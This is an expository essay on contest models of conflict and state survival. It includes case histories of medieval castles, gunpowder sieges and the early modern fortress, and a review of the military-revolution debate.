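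The exponent of 2 in Lanchester's square law and the exponent m in a contest measure different things. Lanchester's exponent measures how much numbers count relative to quality in a battle whose result is certain. Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's battle as the extreme case in which m is infinite, since the slightest superiority guarantees victory. If battles are that decisive but wars are not, something outside the battles must be protecting the losers.

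Hirshleifer suggested what it might be. In the formula above, a side that makes no effort gets nothing, however little its enemy spends. He thought this suited an open battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose their effect. Where the weaker side has refuges, or the winner gets tired and distracted, he proposed that success should depend on the difference between the two efforts:

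p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C₂ − C₁)))

Here k plays a role like that of m. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 on fighting. The second does best by spending nothing, and still keeps 6.7 per cent of the prize because finding and taking everything takes effort even when nobody resists. When the prize is worth 100 to both, neither side has a reason to start fighting and they share it equally.

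*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, by the economist Christian Ewerhart, analyzes this second formula and finds four possible outcomes: peace, submission, insurgency and war. In the model, better weapons often start conflicts and less often end them. Ewerhart also explains why the second formula fits military experience better. Each extra soldier should add more than the last until an army matches its enemy, and less after that, but in the first formula the added value starts to fall before the two sides are equal.

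### When several contenders last

Both formulas describe a single contest, but the number of states depends on what happens after many contests. Hirshleifer used *anarchy* to mean any situation in which rivals seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His chapter *Anarchy and its breakdown* (2009) gives as examples relations between states, gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Such arrangements can be orderly, and some last.

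In Hirshleifer's model, as summarised in *Predatory equilibria* (Wittenberg, 2022), contenders compete for a fixed resource, such as a gold field, and each divides its effort between working its own part and fighting for more. Fighting reduces income now, but a contender who wins has more resources later. According to *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995), several contenders can last only if decisiveness is low enough and each contender's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) puts the limit on decisiveness, m, in this model at 1.

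A simple calculation shows why the limit is 1. Suppose two rivals spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and each year's fighting divides the land between them according to the first success function. If one has x times as much land as the other this year, it will have x^m times as much next year. If the larger rival starts with 10 per cent more land and m is 0.5, its lead falls to 5 per cent after one year and 2 per cent after two, and the rivals approach equality. If m is 2, the lead grows to 21 per cent after one year and 46 per cent after two, and after five years the larger rival has 21 times as much land as the smaller.

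Contenders can be unequal even when m is below 1. If one spends a 10% larger share of its income on fighting than the other, it eventually holds 1.1 times as much land when m is 0.5, 2.4 times as much when m is 0.9, and six times as much when m is 0.95. Both survive in all these cases if the smaller one still has enough to live on, which is why Hirshleifer needed the second condition. A poor region could lose contenders after a run of bad harvests, even if weapons did not change.

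Hausken finds that the first condition depends on treating each contender as a single person. In his model, each contender is a group whose members decide separately how much to fight, and each member would rather leave the fighting to the others. These groups can coexist even when m is above 1, although a disturbance upsets the balance more easily at high values of m. The number of groups that can last still falls as decisiveness rises.

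It also rises as fighting becomes more expensive. Bean's argument seems to imply the opposite, probably because it concerns a different kind of expense. If every unit of fighting costs more, everyone fights less and weak groups are safer. Bean's argument was about a fixed cost, which small polities could not reduce by fighting less.

Wittenberg suggests that m rises with more sophisticated weapons, because they give their owners more power over how wealth is divided, and with better storage, because nobody can seize much of a harvest that rots. The point about storage is convincing, but the one about weapons is too general, because a well-designed fortress is also sophisticated military technology and it helps its owner keep what he has. In Wittenberg's own model, people fight over what they produce, so the total they fight over can shrink. When m is high in this model, a small change in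 conditions can cause a sudden jump in inequality and output.

### Chance and outside powers

Repeated conquest can leave a single state even when strength makes no difference to who wins. In *A model for the emergence of geopolitical division*, the physicist Marcelo Kuperman (2018) simulated 400 equal states on a grid and first let chance decide every fight. The number of states fell quickly to about ten, then more slowly until one state held the whole grid. In this model, a state that loses all its land through bad luck never comes back. A fall in the number of states is therefore weak evidence that large states had a military advantage, unless we also know how often new states appeared.

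In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (2013), David Levine and Salvatore Modica model societies that fight over land. The more powerful ones usually win, but upsets happen. Over a very long period, the system spends most of its time in whichever arrangement would take the most unlikely series of upsets to destroy. They find that this tends to be hegemony, with one society holding all the land, as long as outsiders have little influence.

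A hegemon lasts because a rebellion starts small. In an example with invented numbers, one province out of ten rebels and has to win four others before it is as large as what remains of the empire. If its chance in each fight is one in twenty, it succeeds once in 160,000 attempts. If an outside power sends enough help to raise each chance to one in four, it succeeds once in 256. Real chances would improve as the rebellion grew. Outside help can also keep two large rivals in balance, because the outsider can support whichever is losing. England was well placed to do this in continental Europe because the Channel protected it.

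In *Survival of the Weakest* (2022), Levine and Modica distinguish extractive societies, whose rulers take a large share of output, from inclusive ones. They assume that extractive societies have the advantage in a direct fight with inclusive ones. Three outcomes are then possible: an extractive hegemony, a balance between extractive societies, or a balance between inclusive ones. They argue that the cannon made a balance between inclusive societies possible in Europe. Bean gave siege guns nearly the opposite role, arguing that they helped destroy small polities, but both accounts are compatible with a balance among a few large states.

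The theory has two limitations as an explanation of European history. It predicts hegemony only in the very long run, and a balance may last for centuries before it collapses. It also takes the outside powers as given, so a full explanation of why Europe remained divided must include why no continental ruler conquered them. The reason may involve ships and sea crossings more than any weapon used on land.

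### Why a square-law advantage need not produce one state

A large army that wins every battle under the square law still has to reach its enemies, and Kuperman's other simulations include this difficulty. In them, a state's power grows with its area but falls as its border gets longer or lies further from its capital, which is a version of Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient. The stronger state usually wins a fight but can lose. The number of states falls at first, as it does when chance decides fights, but if longer or more distant borders reduce power enough, several states remain and keep fighting over their borders. Their number did not change over at least 50,000 further steps, ten times as long as it took to settle.

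The number of states that survive depends on γ, the rate at which overextension reduces power. If power falls with border length, the number of survivors grows with γ², so doubling γ leaves four times as many states. If power falls with distance from the capital, doubling γ leaves about 1.6 times as many in the version Kuperman fitted. Kuperman left out changes in military technology and did not let large states break up. The model shows that overextension can stop conquest well before one state remains, but it cannot establish whether this happened in Europe.

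Fortification lets defenders aim while attackers have to shoot at walls or search for hidden enemies. Seymour Deitchman modelled this kind of fight for guerrilla warfare in 1962. Suppose 100 defenders hide among 1,000 possible positions, and the attackers stand in the open and fire at these positions at random. If everyone shoots equally well, the attackers need more than 447 men to win, whereas slightly more than 100 would be enough if the defenders were in the open too. With 200 hidden defenders, the attackers need more than 632. A large enough army can still take a fortress, but it needs extra men for each one on its route, unless it can safely bypass some of them.

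Small powers can also fight together. Gordon Tullock, the economist who introduced the first success function, extended it to any number of rivals by dividing each rival's C^m by the sum of C^m for all rivals. Suppose one power makes an effort of 40 and three others make 20 each. The table gives the largest power's chance of winning when the others fight separately and when they combine their efforts perfectly.

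| Decisiveness (m) | Largest power's chance against three separate rivals | Largest power's chance against the three combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 57% | 31% |
| 3 | 73% | 23% |

When m is 1, the three smaller powers gain nothing by combining. As m rises, the largest power becomes more dangerous to each of them alone but weaker against all three together, so weapons that make conquest easier also make an alliance more valuable. But the table assumes that the allies trust each other and act as one. If they arrive one after another, they lose the advantage of combining, as the two forces of 500 did. The largest power can also offer one of them a share of the gains to stay out of the war.

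Finally, the winner has to keep control of the territory it conquers. The 707 survivors in the earlier example could beat a third force of 500 and still have 500 men. If they first leave 100 men in each of the two conquered territories, only 507 fight the third battle and about 85 survive, too few to garrison the third territory. They could continue only if the conquered territories supplied more soldiers, or more money to hire them, than it took to keep the territories obedient. Lanchester's equations leave out this balance between what conquered territory supplies and what it takes to hold, which can matter more than the exponent.

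## Case history: castles and the divided kingdoms of medieval Europe

Castles helped medieval rulers hold conquered land without running out of men, because a small garrison behind strong walls could control the country around it. But a castle was just as useful to a lord as to a king, so political scientists have usually taken private castles as a sign of weak, divided kingdoms. The economists Desierto and Koyama (2026) argue in *Castles* that private castles helped to hold large kingdoms together.

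### How a castle changed the cost of attack

A castle was the fortified home of a great lord, with high walls, ditches and a strong tower called a keep. Many early castles were cheap. They had a wooden tower on a mound of earth (the motte) beside a fenced yard (the bailey), and a lord's peasants could build one in a single season. Stone keeps needed skilled masons, who had to be paid and could raise the walls by at most 12 feet a year, and the keep at Scarborough took ten years to build.

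Before cannon, an attacker could storm a castle's walls, batter them with stone-throwing engines, dig under them, or starve the garrison. All of these took time or lives. When King John besieged rebels at Rochester in the autumn of 1215, his miners dug a tunnel under the great tower and held it up with timber props. John sent for forty fat pigs to help burn the props, and a corner of the tower came down. *Twelfth Century Great Towers* (Hulme, 2007) describes how the garrison retreated behind the tower's internal wall and kept fighting. Sieges could also be short. Prince Louis of France took Rochester within a week in 1216, according to the history site Magna Carta 800th, while Barnard Castle in Durham held out against the Scots that year.

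The historian W. L. Warren thought a castle needed only enough strength and supplies to last a few months, because most besiegers could not stay longer. If 50 men hold a castle for 90 days against 1,000, the defence takes 4,500 soldier-days and the attack takes 90,000, or twenty times as many. If the besiegers are vassals who owe forty days' service, their king has to pay them for the other fifty. He could probably afford this against one rebel, but not against ten at once.

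An army could march past a castle. *Dover Castle and Royal Power in twelfth-century Kent* points out that historians almost all agree castles had only a limited ability to block large forces. But a garrison left in the rear could ride out and attack supply wagons, and an invader could not safely occupy the land nearby. R. Allen Brown, the leading historian of English castles, thought a castle's use as a base for controlling the countryside mattered more than the strength of its walls. This use also made castles the main targets in war. Desierto and Koyama list 60 engagements in the English civil war of 1215–17 and class only three as pitched battles. Armies so rarely met in the open in that war that Lanchester's square law had little chance to apply.

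### Whether castles or fragmentation came first

In the usual account, raids led both to the spread of castles and to the division of kingdoms. From about 800, Scandinavians in longships could strike far up the rivers of western Europe, and Magyar horsemen later raided hundreds of miles from the Hungarian plain. A king's army could not be everywhere, so local lords organised the defence, built strongholds and kept the power that came with them.

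Raids explain why people needed fortifications, but not why lords owned them. England faced the same Scandinavian raiders, and Alfred the Great, king of Wessex from 871 to 899, responded by building fortified towns called burhs, which he controlled himself. On the continent, the Carolingian dynasty, which had united much of western Europe under Charlemagne, was losing control. Its government had relied on sharing out plunder from new conquests, and the conquests had stopped. Charlemagne's grandsons divided the empire in 843. Private castles multiplied mainly in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, so they cannot have caused the original break-up. But they can help explain why power kept passing down from kings to counts, and from counts to the holders of single castles, and why later kings found it hard to take back.

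Historians often trace the first private castles to the reign of Charles the Bald, the grandson of Charlemagne who received the western kingdom. His Edict of Pîtres of 864 ordered the demolition of fortifications built without his permission, which suggests that lords were already fortifying against the crown. *The Edict of Pîtres, Carolingian Defence Against the Vikings* (MacLean 2020) finds serious problems with this story. If MacLean is right, there is even less reason to think that castles broke up the Carolingian state.

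Ireland had many kings and few if any castles before Anglo-Norman lords arrived around 1170, so a country could be thoroughly divided without castles. In Scotland, castles spread as the crown grew stronger. David I, who reigned from 1124 to 1153, settled Norman and French lords in the lowlands and encouraged them to build castles as a way of extending royal government.

The Norman conquest of England is the clearest case of castles enlarging a ruler's territory. William I put two-thirds of his castles in towns, and building the one at Lincoln destroyed 166 houses. The chronicler Orderic Vitalis, writing in the early twelfth century, thought the English "could put up only a weak resistance" because they had hardly any castles. Horrocks, who quotes him in a thesis on the castles of northern England, cites an estimate of 500 Norman castles. A few thousand Normans could not have held the country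 without them. Castles therefore gave an advantage to whoever could build and man them first, which in England in 1066 was the invader.

### Counting the castles

Brown listed the castles that appear in English written records between 1154, when Henry II became king, and 1216, when his son John died. Desierto and Koyama take their figures for 1154 from Brown and those for 1214 from GoConqr's *King Henry II and the restoration of royal authority*, a revision aid for students.

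| Year | Baronial castles | Royal castles | Total | Royal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1154 | 225 | 49 | 274 | 18% |
| 1214 | 179 | 93 | 272 | 34% |

The total comes from a revision aid, which is a weak source, but it is close to the figure of about 275 castles that The Magna Carta Project gives for the end of John's reign. The number of castles hardly changed in sixty years, while the crown nearly doubled its share. Henry II used his undisputed title and the barons' rivalries to recover castles that the barons had seized or built during the civil war before his accession. He also spent about £21,000 on castle works, including £6,500 at Dover.

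Many castles do not appear in written records. Archaeologists estimate that lords and kings occupied 500 to 600 at any one time after the Norman conquest, and a large proportion of known sites have no written history before 1200. Chroniclers' totals are unreliable. Robert of Torigny put the number of castles built during the civil war of 1139–53 at 1,115 in one place and 126 in another. The unrecorded castles were probably mostly small, wooden and baronial, since royal clerks had more reason to record the king's own. The king's true share of castles in 1154 was therefore probably below 18 per cent.

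*Tracing the Origins of the Early Modern State*, by the political scientists Cappelen and Hariri (2022), uses this kind of count to measure state-building across Europe. A common definition of the modern state, from the sociologist Max Weber, is an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in its territory. Cappelen and Hariri propose measuring progress towards that monopoly by the share of castles under the crown's control. They sampled castles from national registries and recorded each one's location and owner year by year. The University of Copenhagen's *Castles* project published the data, which run from 1000 to 1700. The measure matches what historians have written about the growth of the state in Denmark, Sweden and England. Cappelen and Hariri write that private castles threatened rulers' efforts to centralise power, so rulers banned new ones and captured or demolished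 old ones.

Desierto and Koyama used the same data for England, France and Castile between 1088 and 1500 and found no general trend towards royal control. The crown held about 24 per cent of castles in England and 8 per cent in France, and its share never rose above 39 per cent in any of the three. This is evidence against the view that medieval kings were steadily disarming their barons. Cappelen and Hariri could still be right about the two centuries after 1500, when Louis XIII of France, for example, demolished fortresses in the interior of his kingdom. Royal control could also change greatly for a time without producing a trend over four centuries, as it did under Henry II and his sons.

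Both sides rely on knowing who each castle belonged to, and medieval law made this uncertain. In France especially, a lord who held a castle from the king had to hand it over on demand if the king had a reasonable cause, such as an invasion. Historians call this *renderability*. The king's own castles were held by constables who might not obey him. Henry I granted custody of Rochester Castle to the archbishops of Canterbury in 1127 but kept the allegiance that its holders owed him. In 1215 Reginald of Cornhill, both the king's sheriff and the archbishop's constable, let the rebels take it. A dataset has to record Rochester as royal or not, but neither label would show whether King John could rely on it.

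Simply counting castles also gives a wooden tower the same weight as Dover, and some historians doubt that most English castles had much military purpose. In 1247 Henry III told his constable at Dover to show a French visitor how magnificent the castle was. But display could also help defence, because a rival who was impressed by a castle might never attack it.

### Castles as security for a king's promise

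Desierto and Koyama begin with the difficulty kings had recruiting supporters. A king could not rule alone, so he offered barons a share in the realm in return for their men and money. Once a baron had committed them, the king could break the bargain, and no court could hold him to it. A baron who expected this would stay out or demand more. But if he kept his own castle, he could withdraw to it with part of his resources, which gave the king a reason to keep his word. The same reasoning could apply to any agents, human or artificial, that pool resources without an outside enforcer.

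In the formal model, the king approaches the barons one at a time. Each has resources, partly protected by castles, and will not join for less than a certain share of the realm. The king can pay a newcomer out of his own share or out of the shares of barons who have already joined. If he takes from the earlier members, some of them rebel and withdraw whatever their castles protect. The newcomer either accepts the offer or fights to stay independent, and he is more likely to win if a rebellion has weakened the king.

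If castles are very valuable, every baron joins the realm and the king keeps all his promises. If they are worth little, some barons stay out and others rebel. If their value is in between, the realm can be either large with some rebellion or small and loyal.

A simplified case shows how the promise becomes believable. Two barons contribute 10 each to a realm worth 20. Each takes 30 per cent of it and the king keeps 40 per cent, so the king receives 8. If he seizes one baron's share and the baron can do nothing, the king has 70 per cent of 20, which is 14. Now suppose that the baron can withdraw an amount w. Cheating him leaves the king worse off if:

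0.7 × (20 − w) < 8

This holds when w is more than about 8.6, so the baron has to be able to take back about 86 per cent of what he put in. That is a large share for a castle to protect. Desierto and Koyama count the resources near a castle as part of its value, but a besieging army could still burn the crops and drive off the cattle.

A larger realm makes it harder for one baron to deter the king. Suppose there are four barons instead of two, each contributing 10 and taking 15 per cent, while the king still keeps 40 per cent. The king receives 16 if he is honest. The table shows how much each rebel must withdraw to make cheating unprofitable if the king seizes every rebel's share.

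| Barons who rebel | Each has to withdraw more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 6.0 |

A single baron cannot deter the king even by withdrawing his whole contribution, because his share is a small addition to the king's and his departure is a small loss to the realm. All four barons together can deter him if each withdraws a little over 60 per cent of his contribution. So in a kingdom with a hundred barons, a castle protects its owner well only if he can expect others to rebel with him.

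The revolt against King John suggests that barons did take each other's castles into account. *Magna Carta*, a related study by Desierto, Hall and Koyama, treats the charter of 1215, which limited the king's powers, as a bargain between his loyal barons and the rebels. It uses data on all the English barons of the time and their family ties. A baron was more likely to join the rebels if those in his family held more castles. But this also fits the standard view that castles make revolt easier. Desierto and Koyama reply that castles make revolts rarer overall but make barons more willing to join one that has started. The data from 1215 can test only the second part of that claim.

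### Problems with the model

In the worked case, each baron hands over 10 and gets back 6. In the full model too, the barons as a group receive less than they contribute, because the realm is worth only what they bring to it and the king always keeps a share. In the worked case, union would have to raise the value of the realm from 20 to more than 33 before each baron did better than he would alone. Protection from raiders or a share of conquered land might have been worth that much, but the model leaves them out. The model is therefore better at explaining why a baron could trust the king's offer than why he wanted it.

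The proof that castles make barons readier to join is also flawed. A baron who fights the king and loses joins on the same terms as one who accepted at once, so he loses nothing by fighting. He therefore accepts only if membership is worth at least as much to him as independence, whatever his chance of winning. The proof nevertheless relies on his chance of winning, and assumes that other barons' castles reduce that chance during a rebellion. By the model's own definitions they increase it, because rebels who withdraw their castles leave the king weaker. A narrower argument survives, that castles attract barons by giving the king a reason to honour his promises.

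The assumption that only a baron's own castle protects him fits some of the evidence from Kent. Odo of Bayeux, William I's half-brother, had huge estates there but built no castles on the manors he kept for himself. He relied on custody of the king's castles, and *Dover Castle and Royal Power* gives this as one reason he was so vulnerable when he lost royal favour. Reginald of Cornhill's handover of Rochester is evidence against the assumption, since he gave the rebels a castle he did not own.

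Medieval kings also behaved partly as the model predicts. Philip Augustus of France, who conquered Normandy from John in 1204, granted many of its castles to his own vassals instead of keeping them. In the remote Auvergne, he let one lord hold three castles and two bishops hold nine between them. He required the new holders to return their castles on request, which gave him the use of the fortresses without the cost of garrisoning them. Desierto and Koyama take this as evidence that a strong king gained from having armed vassals. It may equally show that he had no alternative, because a king with few officials and little tax income would have had to delegate whether or not castles made his promises credible.

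Their use of the English figures is less convincing. They cite the 225 baronial castles of 1154 as evidence that castles extended Norman authority over England, but that count dates from the end of a long civil war in which barons had built many new castles and taken over royal ones. The model has only one king, whereas the barons could choose between Stephen and his cousin Matilda. When two people claim the throne, a baron with a castle can support whichever one offers him more, and the castle may prolong the war instead of preventing it.

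The events that followed fit the theory better. Between 1154 and 1214 the crown roughly doubled its castles while the barons lost a fifth of theirs, and in 1215 many barons rebelled against King John, whom they did not trust. John had also demanded heavy taxes and lost Normandy, so a shortage of baronial castles was at most part of the cause.

Broader evidence on political stability is indirect. Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney compared how long rulers reigned in Europe and the Middle East, a measure that *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* describes as a basic indicator of stability. They found that European politics became more stable after 1100 and credited feudal institutions. Private castles were spreading at the time, but so were towns, written law and more regular royal government, and the length of reigns does not show how much each contributed.

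### What each view predicts when defence becomes cheap

On the standard view, which is close to Quester's rule, kingdoms should shrink and revolts become more common. Desierto and Koyama predict the opposite, provided that the barons own the defences and the king still needs their help. They limit the claim mainly to the years 900 to 1300. It does not cover the Carolingian empire, where counts held office from the crown and the army drew on large numbers of part-time militia.

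The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. If a baron with his own castle and garrison counts as a polity, even when he has sworn loyalty to a king, then both views predict many polities when territory is easy to defend. The large realm in Desierto and Koyama's model is a coalition of armed lords under one king, closer to a permanent alliance than to a modern state. Castles could therefore have enlarged the area that recognised the king of France while making it harder for him to rule it directly.

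The remaining disagreement is over whether revolts should become rarer as kings take over private castles, or as weapons such as cannon make the walls useless. They should on the standard view, but in the coalition model they should become more common, at least until kings find another way to make their promises believable. England had many revolts in the fifteenth century, after castles had lost much of their value, but it also had rival claimants to the throne, as it had under Stephen. Cappelen and Hariri's data would allow a better test. If revolts were rarer in the kingdoms and decades where barons held a larger share of the castles, after allowing for disputed successions, that would be good evidence for the coalition model.

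## Case history: gunpowder, new fortresses and the larger kingdoms

A castle's owner could hold a king to his promises only while the walls kept the king's army out. From about 1430 heavy guns could break those walls, and by about 1520 engineers knew how to build walls that could withstand the guns. Between those dates France and Spain became large kingdoms with strong central governments. Many historians partly credit the guns for this, but the guns never produced a single European empire.

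### How cannon became able to break walls

The first cannon were cheap and weak. In England in 1353 a small gun cost 13s 4d, a fifth of the price of a springald, an older machine that shot heavy bolts. Clifford Rogers finds in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War* that gunners at first fired mainly into the town, wrecking houses, while hunger still decided most sieges. Henry V of England brought many large bombards (heavy guns that fired stone balls) to Rouen in 1418, but the city held out for nearly six months. Cherbourg held out for seven months that year.

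Sieges then became much shorter. Harfleur resisted the English for more than three months in 1440, but surrendered to the French after seventeen days of bombardment in 1449. Bayeux lasted sixteen days in 1450, and in 1451 the guns brought down much of Blaye's town wall in five days. Rogers dates the change to the 1420s and 1430s, though a few very strong places still held out for months against weak artillery.

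He attributes it to several improvements made between 1400 and 1430. In 1400 the barrel of a large bombard was little longer than the ball was wide, and by 1430 it was at least three times as long. The powder pushed the ball for longer, so the ball left faster, and a ball that leaves twice as fast hits with four times the energy. Longer barrels also sped up loading, because crews with short barrels had to seal the ball in place with wet mud and straw and wait for the mud to dry. Loading had been so slow that when one gunner fired three shots in a day, each at a different target, people thought he must be in league with the devil, and he had to make a pilgrimage from Metz to Rome. Powder makers also learned to dry their powder into grains, which burned faster, and ironworkers to get more metal from the same ore.

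These changes cut the price of a cannon by about a third, but owning enough cannons became expensive. The writer Christine de Pizan thought in 1409 that an army needed 248 guns to take a well-fortified place, 32 of them firing balls of 200 pounds or more. By 1442 the French government was spending over twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows, lances and other traditional equipment.

### The French campaigns in Normandy and Italy

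Charles VII of France used this artillery to recover Normandy. An English document lists a hundred strongpoints that the French took in 1450, including Rouen, Cherbourg and Château Gaillard. All three had needed long sieges a generation earlier. Guienne, in the south-west, fell quickly in 1451, although most of its people preferred English rule.

Many garrisons surrendered quickly once they knew what the guns could do. Tchaouchev (2025), in *Learning When to Fight*, tested whether such knowledge reduced fighting. He collected data on 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463 and compared the years before and after the Ottomans broke the walls of Constantinople with cannon in 1453. Detailed news of that siege reached nearby regions first. Regions one standard deviation closer to Constantinople, measured by the cost of transport, had about one fewer siege over the following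 decade. Tchaouchev argues that attackers and defenders now agreed about who would win, so they bargained instead. He rejects the idea that Europeans had stopped fighting each other in order to face the Ottomans. His explanation still calls for some caution, because the main Italian powers made peace at Lodi in 1454 and Italy was among the first places to hear the news. If he is right, a weapon that favours attack can enlarge states without causing more sieges, because small powers give in sooner.

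The guns of 1450 were so heavy that founders sometimes cast them at the site of the siege. McNeill (2016), in *The Age of Gunpowder Empires, 1450-1800*, describes how an arms race between the king of France and the duke of Burgundy made guns easier to move between 1465 and 1477. Gunmakers replaced large stone balls, which shattered on impact, with small iron ones that did more damage. This allowed them to build smaller guns and mount them on wheels, so the guns could go wherever a heavy wagon could. Attackers could now take a fortress with a few hours of firing instead of months of blockade.

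McNeill drew what is now the standard political conclusion, that whoever controlled the new siege guns became a sovereign and those who could not afford them fell into "a subjection they had not previously experienced". Like Bean, Rogers sees a feedback between taxes and conquest, and he cites an estimate that western European governments doubled their real revenue per head between 1450 and 1500.

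In 1494 Charles VIII of France took his guns the length of Italy to claim the kingdom of Naples, and destroyed several famous fortresses on the way. The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote that a ruler could once hold out behind his walls for a long time, but that now "whenever the open country was lost, the state was lost with it".

In McNeill's account, guns produced empires where a single ruler monopolised them, as happened in Russia, India and the Near East, but not in western Europe, where nobody did. He speculates that the lack of a monopoly there was partly an accident. The best gunmakers lived in the Low Countries under Charles the Bold of Burgundy, who died in 1477 when he charged Swiss pikemen at Nancy without waiting for his own artillery. The French king and the Habsburgs then divided his lands and his gunmakers. McNeill thinks that if one ruler had kept them for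 a generation, he might have dominated Europe.

### The new fortress

In 1500 Florence attacked Pisa with heavy guns and broke through its wall. But while the guns were firing, the Pisans had dug a ditch and built a bank of earth behind the wall. Cannonballs sank into the earth and did little harm. The attack failed, and Florence took the city only in 1509, by cutting off its food.

McNeill says the *trace italienne* grew out of this improvisation. Its low walls had a thick backing of earth and stood behind a wide ditch. Four-sided bastions projected from the walls, so defenders could fire along every stretch of the ditch and attackers had nowhere to shelter. Pisa may have mattered less than McNeill suggests. Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, follows the historian John Hale, who found bastions in Italy from about 1450 and a mature design by the 1520s. Engineers in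 northern Europe developed similar works, and Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, wants historians to drop the Italian name.

The new fortresses made conquest much harder. Charles V inherited Spain, the Low Countries, Austria and much of Italy, and became emperor in 1519. His army destroyed the French field army at Pavia in 1525, but McNeill argues that he could no longer expect France's fortresses to crumble, as they might have in 1450.

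Pisa had needed little more than labour to build its emergency earth bank. A permanent fortress needed long walls, regular repairs and, according to McNeill, even more big guns than the attackers brought. Antwerp began modernising its walls in 1542, and the expense permanently strained the city's finances and left it weaker in the religious wars of the 1560s. *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (Mangini and Petroff, 2022) gives this example and adds that some fortifications were out of date before the builders had finished them.

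Siena is the best-known case of a city that ruined itself by building fortifications. According to Mangini and Petroff, it hurried to build new walls against Florence in 1553, had too little money left to hire soldiers to defend them, and surrendered quickly. Pessina traces the idea that the fortifications helped destroy the republic to a 1977 article by Judith Hook, and points out that nobody had made a full study of Siena's military organisation in the republic's last years.

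The siege itself does not fit the story well, because hunger defeated Siena after cannon had failed. Welsh's *The cruel siege of Siena* describes the city entering its second year under siege by the spring of 1555. Its French commander, Blaise de Monluc, expelled 4,400 civilians in February to save food, and about half of them died within eight days, trapped outside the walls. Siena surrendered on 21 April, according to History of War's *Siege of Siena, January 1553- April 1555*, and two years later Philip II of Spain gave it to the duke of Florence.

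Siena's defences held long enough for help to come, but the allied field army had lost at Marciano in August 1554 and nobody replaced it. Parrott, in *The Utility of Fortifications in Early Modern Europe*, thinks lesser rulers commonly made the mistake of building impressive fortresses without paying for a field army. A fortress could only delay an attacker until a friendly army drove him off. If he is right, a state had to be able to afford both, and Siena's walls ruined it by using up money it needed for soldiers.

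### Larger armies

The new fortresses also made attack more expensive, because besiegers needed larger armies. An army that could not storm a town had to surround it and wait, out of range of the guns on the bastions. A ring of trenches 1.5 kilometres from the centre of a town is about 9 kilometres long, and one 2.5 kilometres away is almost 16. If each kilometre needs 1,000 men, holding the longer ring takes about 16,000 men instead of 9,000. These numbers are only illustrative, but real siege armies were often larger, and Charles V had 55,000 men at Metz in 1552.

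Parker thinks the need to starve out such towns caused the first big increase in armies, in the 1530s. His estimates of the total number of soldiers that each government paid include these:

| Decade | Spanish monarchy | France | Dutch Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1470s | 20,000 | 40,000 | – |
| 1550s | 150,000 | 50,000 | – |
| 1590s | 200,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 1630s | 300,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
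| 1700s | 50,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |

The last Spanish figure covers only Spain itself, so the true decline was smaller than it looks. The Dutch figures show that a small country could keep a large army if it was rich enough.

Fortresses cannot explain all of this growth. Pikemen had already replaced most of the knights, and a pikeman's equipment cost little more than a week of his wages, so governments could arm as many men as they could pay and feed. Armies then stopped growing for about forty years, until the 1580s. Parker attributes this to a lack of officials and money, which kept every government from managing a larger force, and he notes that the main increases coincided with administrative reforms. Large armies may therefore have been as much a result of government growth as a cause of it, which was also the difficulty with Bean's revenue figures.

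### An advantage for attackers or for the rich

Gunpowder favoured attack for only about ninety years, from 1430 to 1520, but it continued to favour whoever had the most money after the advantage returned to the defence. In 1450 a poor lord could not afford the guns to attack his neighbours, and no wall yet existed that would stop the king's guns. By 1550 such walls existed, but a poor lord could not afford to build one.

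If Quester was right, small states should have recovered after 1520, whereas if Bean was right, all but the rich ones should have kept disappearing. Venice, which had a large revenue, stayed independent for another two and a half centuries, while Siena lost its independence. These two cases are weak evidence, but they fit Bean's argument better.

A large territory was little help to a ruler who could not raise money from it. Maximilian of Habsburg, who became emperor in 1493, ruled far more land than Venice did, but McNeill notes that he lacked the bureaucracy and army to use the new guns.

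### The dispute over the military revolution

In 1955 Michael Roberts, a historian of Sweden, argued in a Belfast lecture that a *military revolution* had changed European war and government. His argument starts in the late sixteenth century, when Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch army, arranged his musketeers in thin lines that fired in turn. This drill required long training, and a government that had paid for it could not sensibly send the men home every winter, so it kept a permanent army. Commanders then used these disciplined troops in more ambitious campaigns, which needed more men and placed a much heavier burden on society.

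Other historians accepted that war had changed but disagreed about when and why.

| Historian | What changed most | When |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Drill and battlefield tactics, which led to permanent armies | 1560–1660 |
| Parker | Fortresses that resisted cannon, and the armies needed to besiege them | 1500–1800 |
| Rogers | Infantry, then artillery, then fortresses, then drill and administration | Several short bursts from the early 1300s |
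| Black | Developments after Roberts's revolution was supposedly over | Mainly the century after 1660 |

In a 1976 article, Parker disputed the first step of Roberts's argument. Spanish and Italian armies had permanent units and regular training well before Maurice, and old-style Spanish troops routed the reformed Swedish army at Nördlingen in 1634. Later research has also weakened the case that Maurice invented firing by turns. Giordano Orsini, who commanded Venice's infantry, wrote a full description of the method in 1563, some thirty years before the Dutch adopted it. Luciano Pezzolo quotes the description in a special issue of *Dimensioni e problemi della ricerca storica* (2022). Soldiers in Japan and China also fired by turns.

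Rogers objects to the idea of a single revolution. He argues that a revolution should be one reversal that takes no longer than a lifetime, while the changes between 1300 and 1800 took five centuries and sometimes cancelled each other out. He instead describes them as *punctuated equilibrium*, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of little change broken by rapid bursts. He thinks each burst was an attempt to correct an imbalance created by the one before. Parker has since adopted the term for the new edition of his book.

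Jeremy Black's 1990 book stressed the period after 1660, but he has since gone further and rejected the whole concept of a military revolution. According to Giampiero Brunelli's introduction to the special issue, Black regards it as a version of older theories of modernisation, which treat every change as a step towards the present. Jacob (2022), in *What Military Revolution?*, would also abandon the concept, because it treats Europe as the only place where military change mattered.

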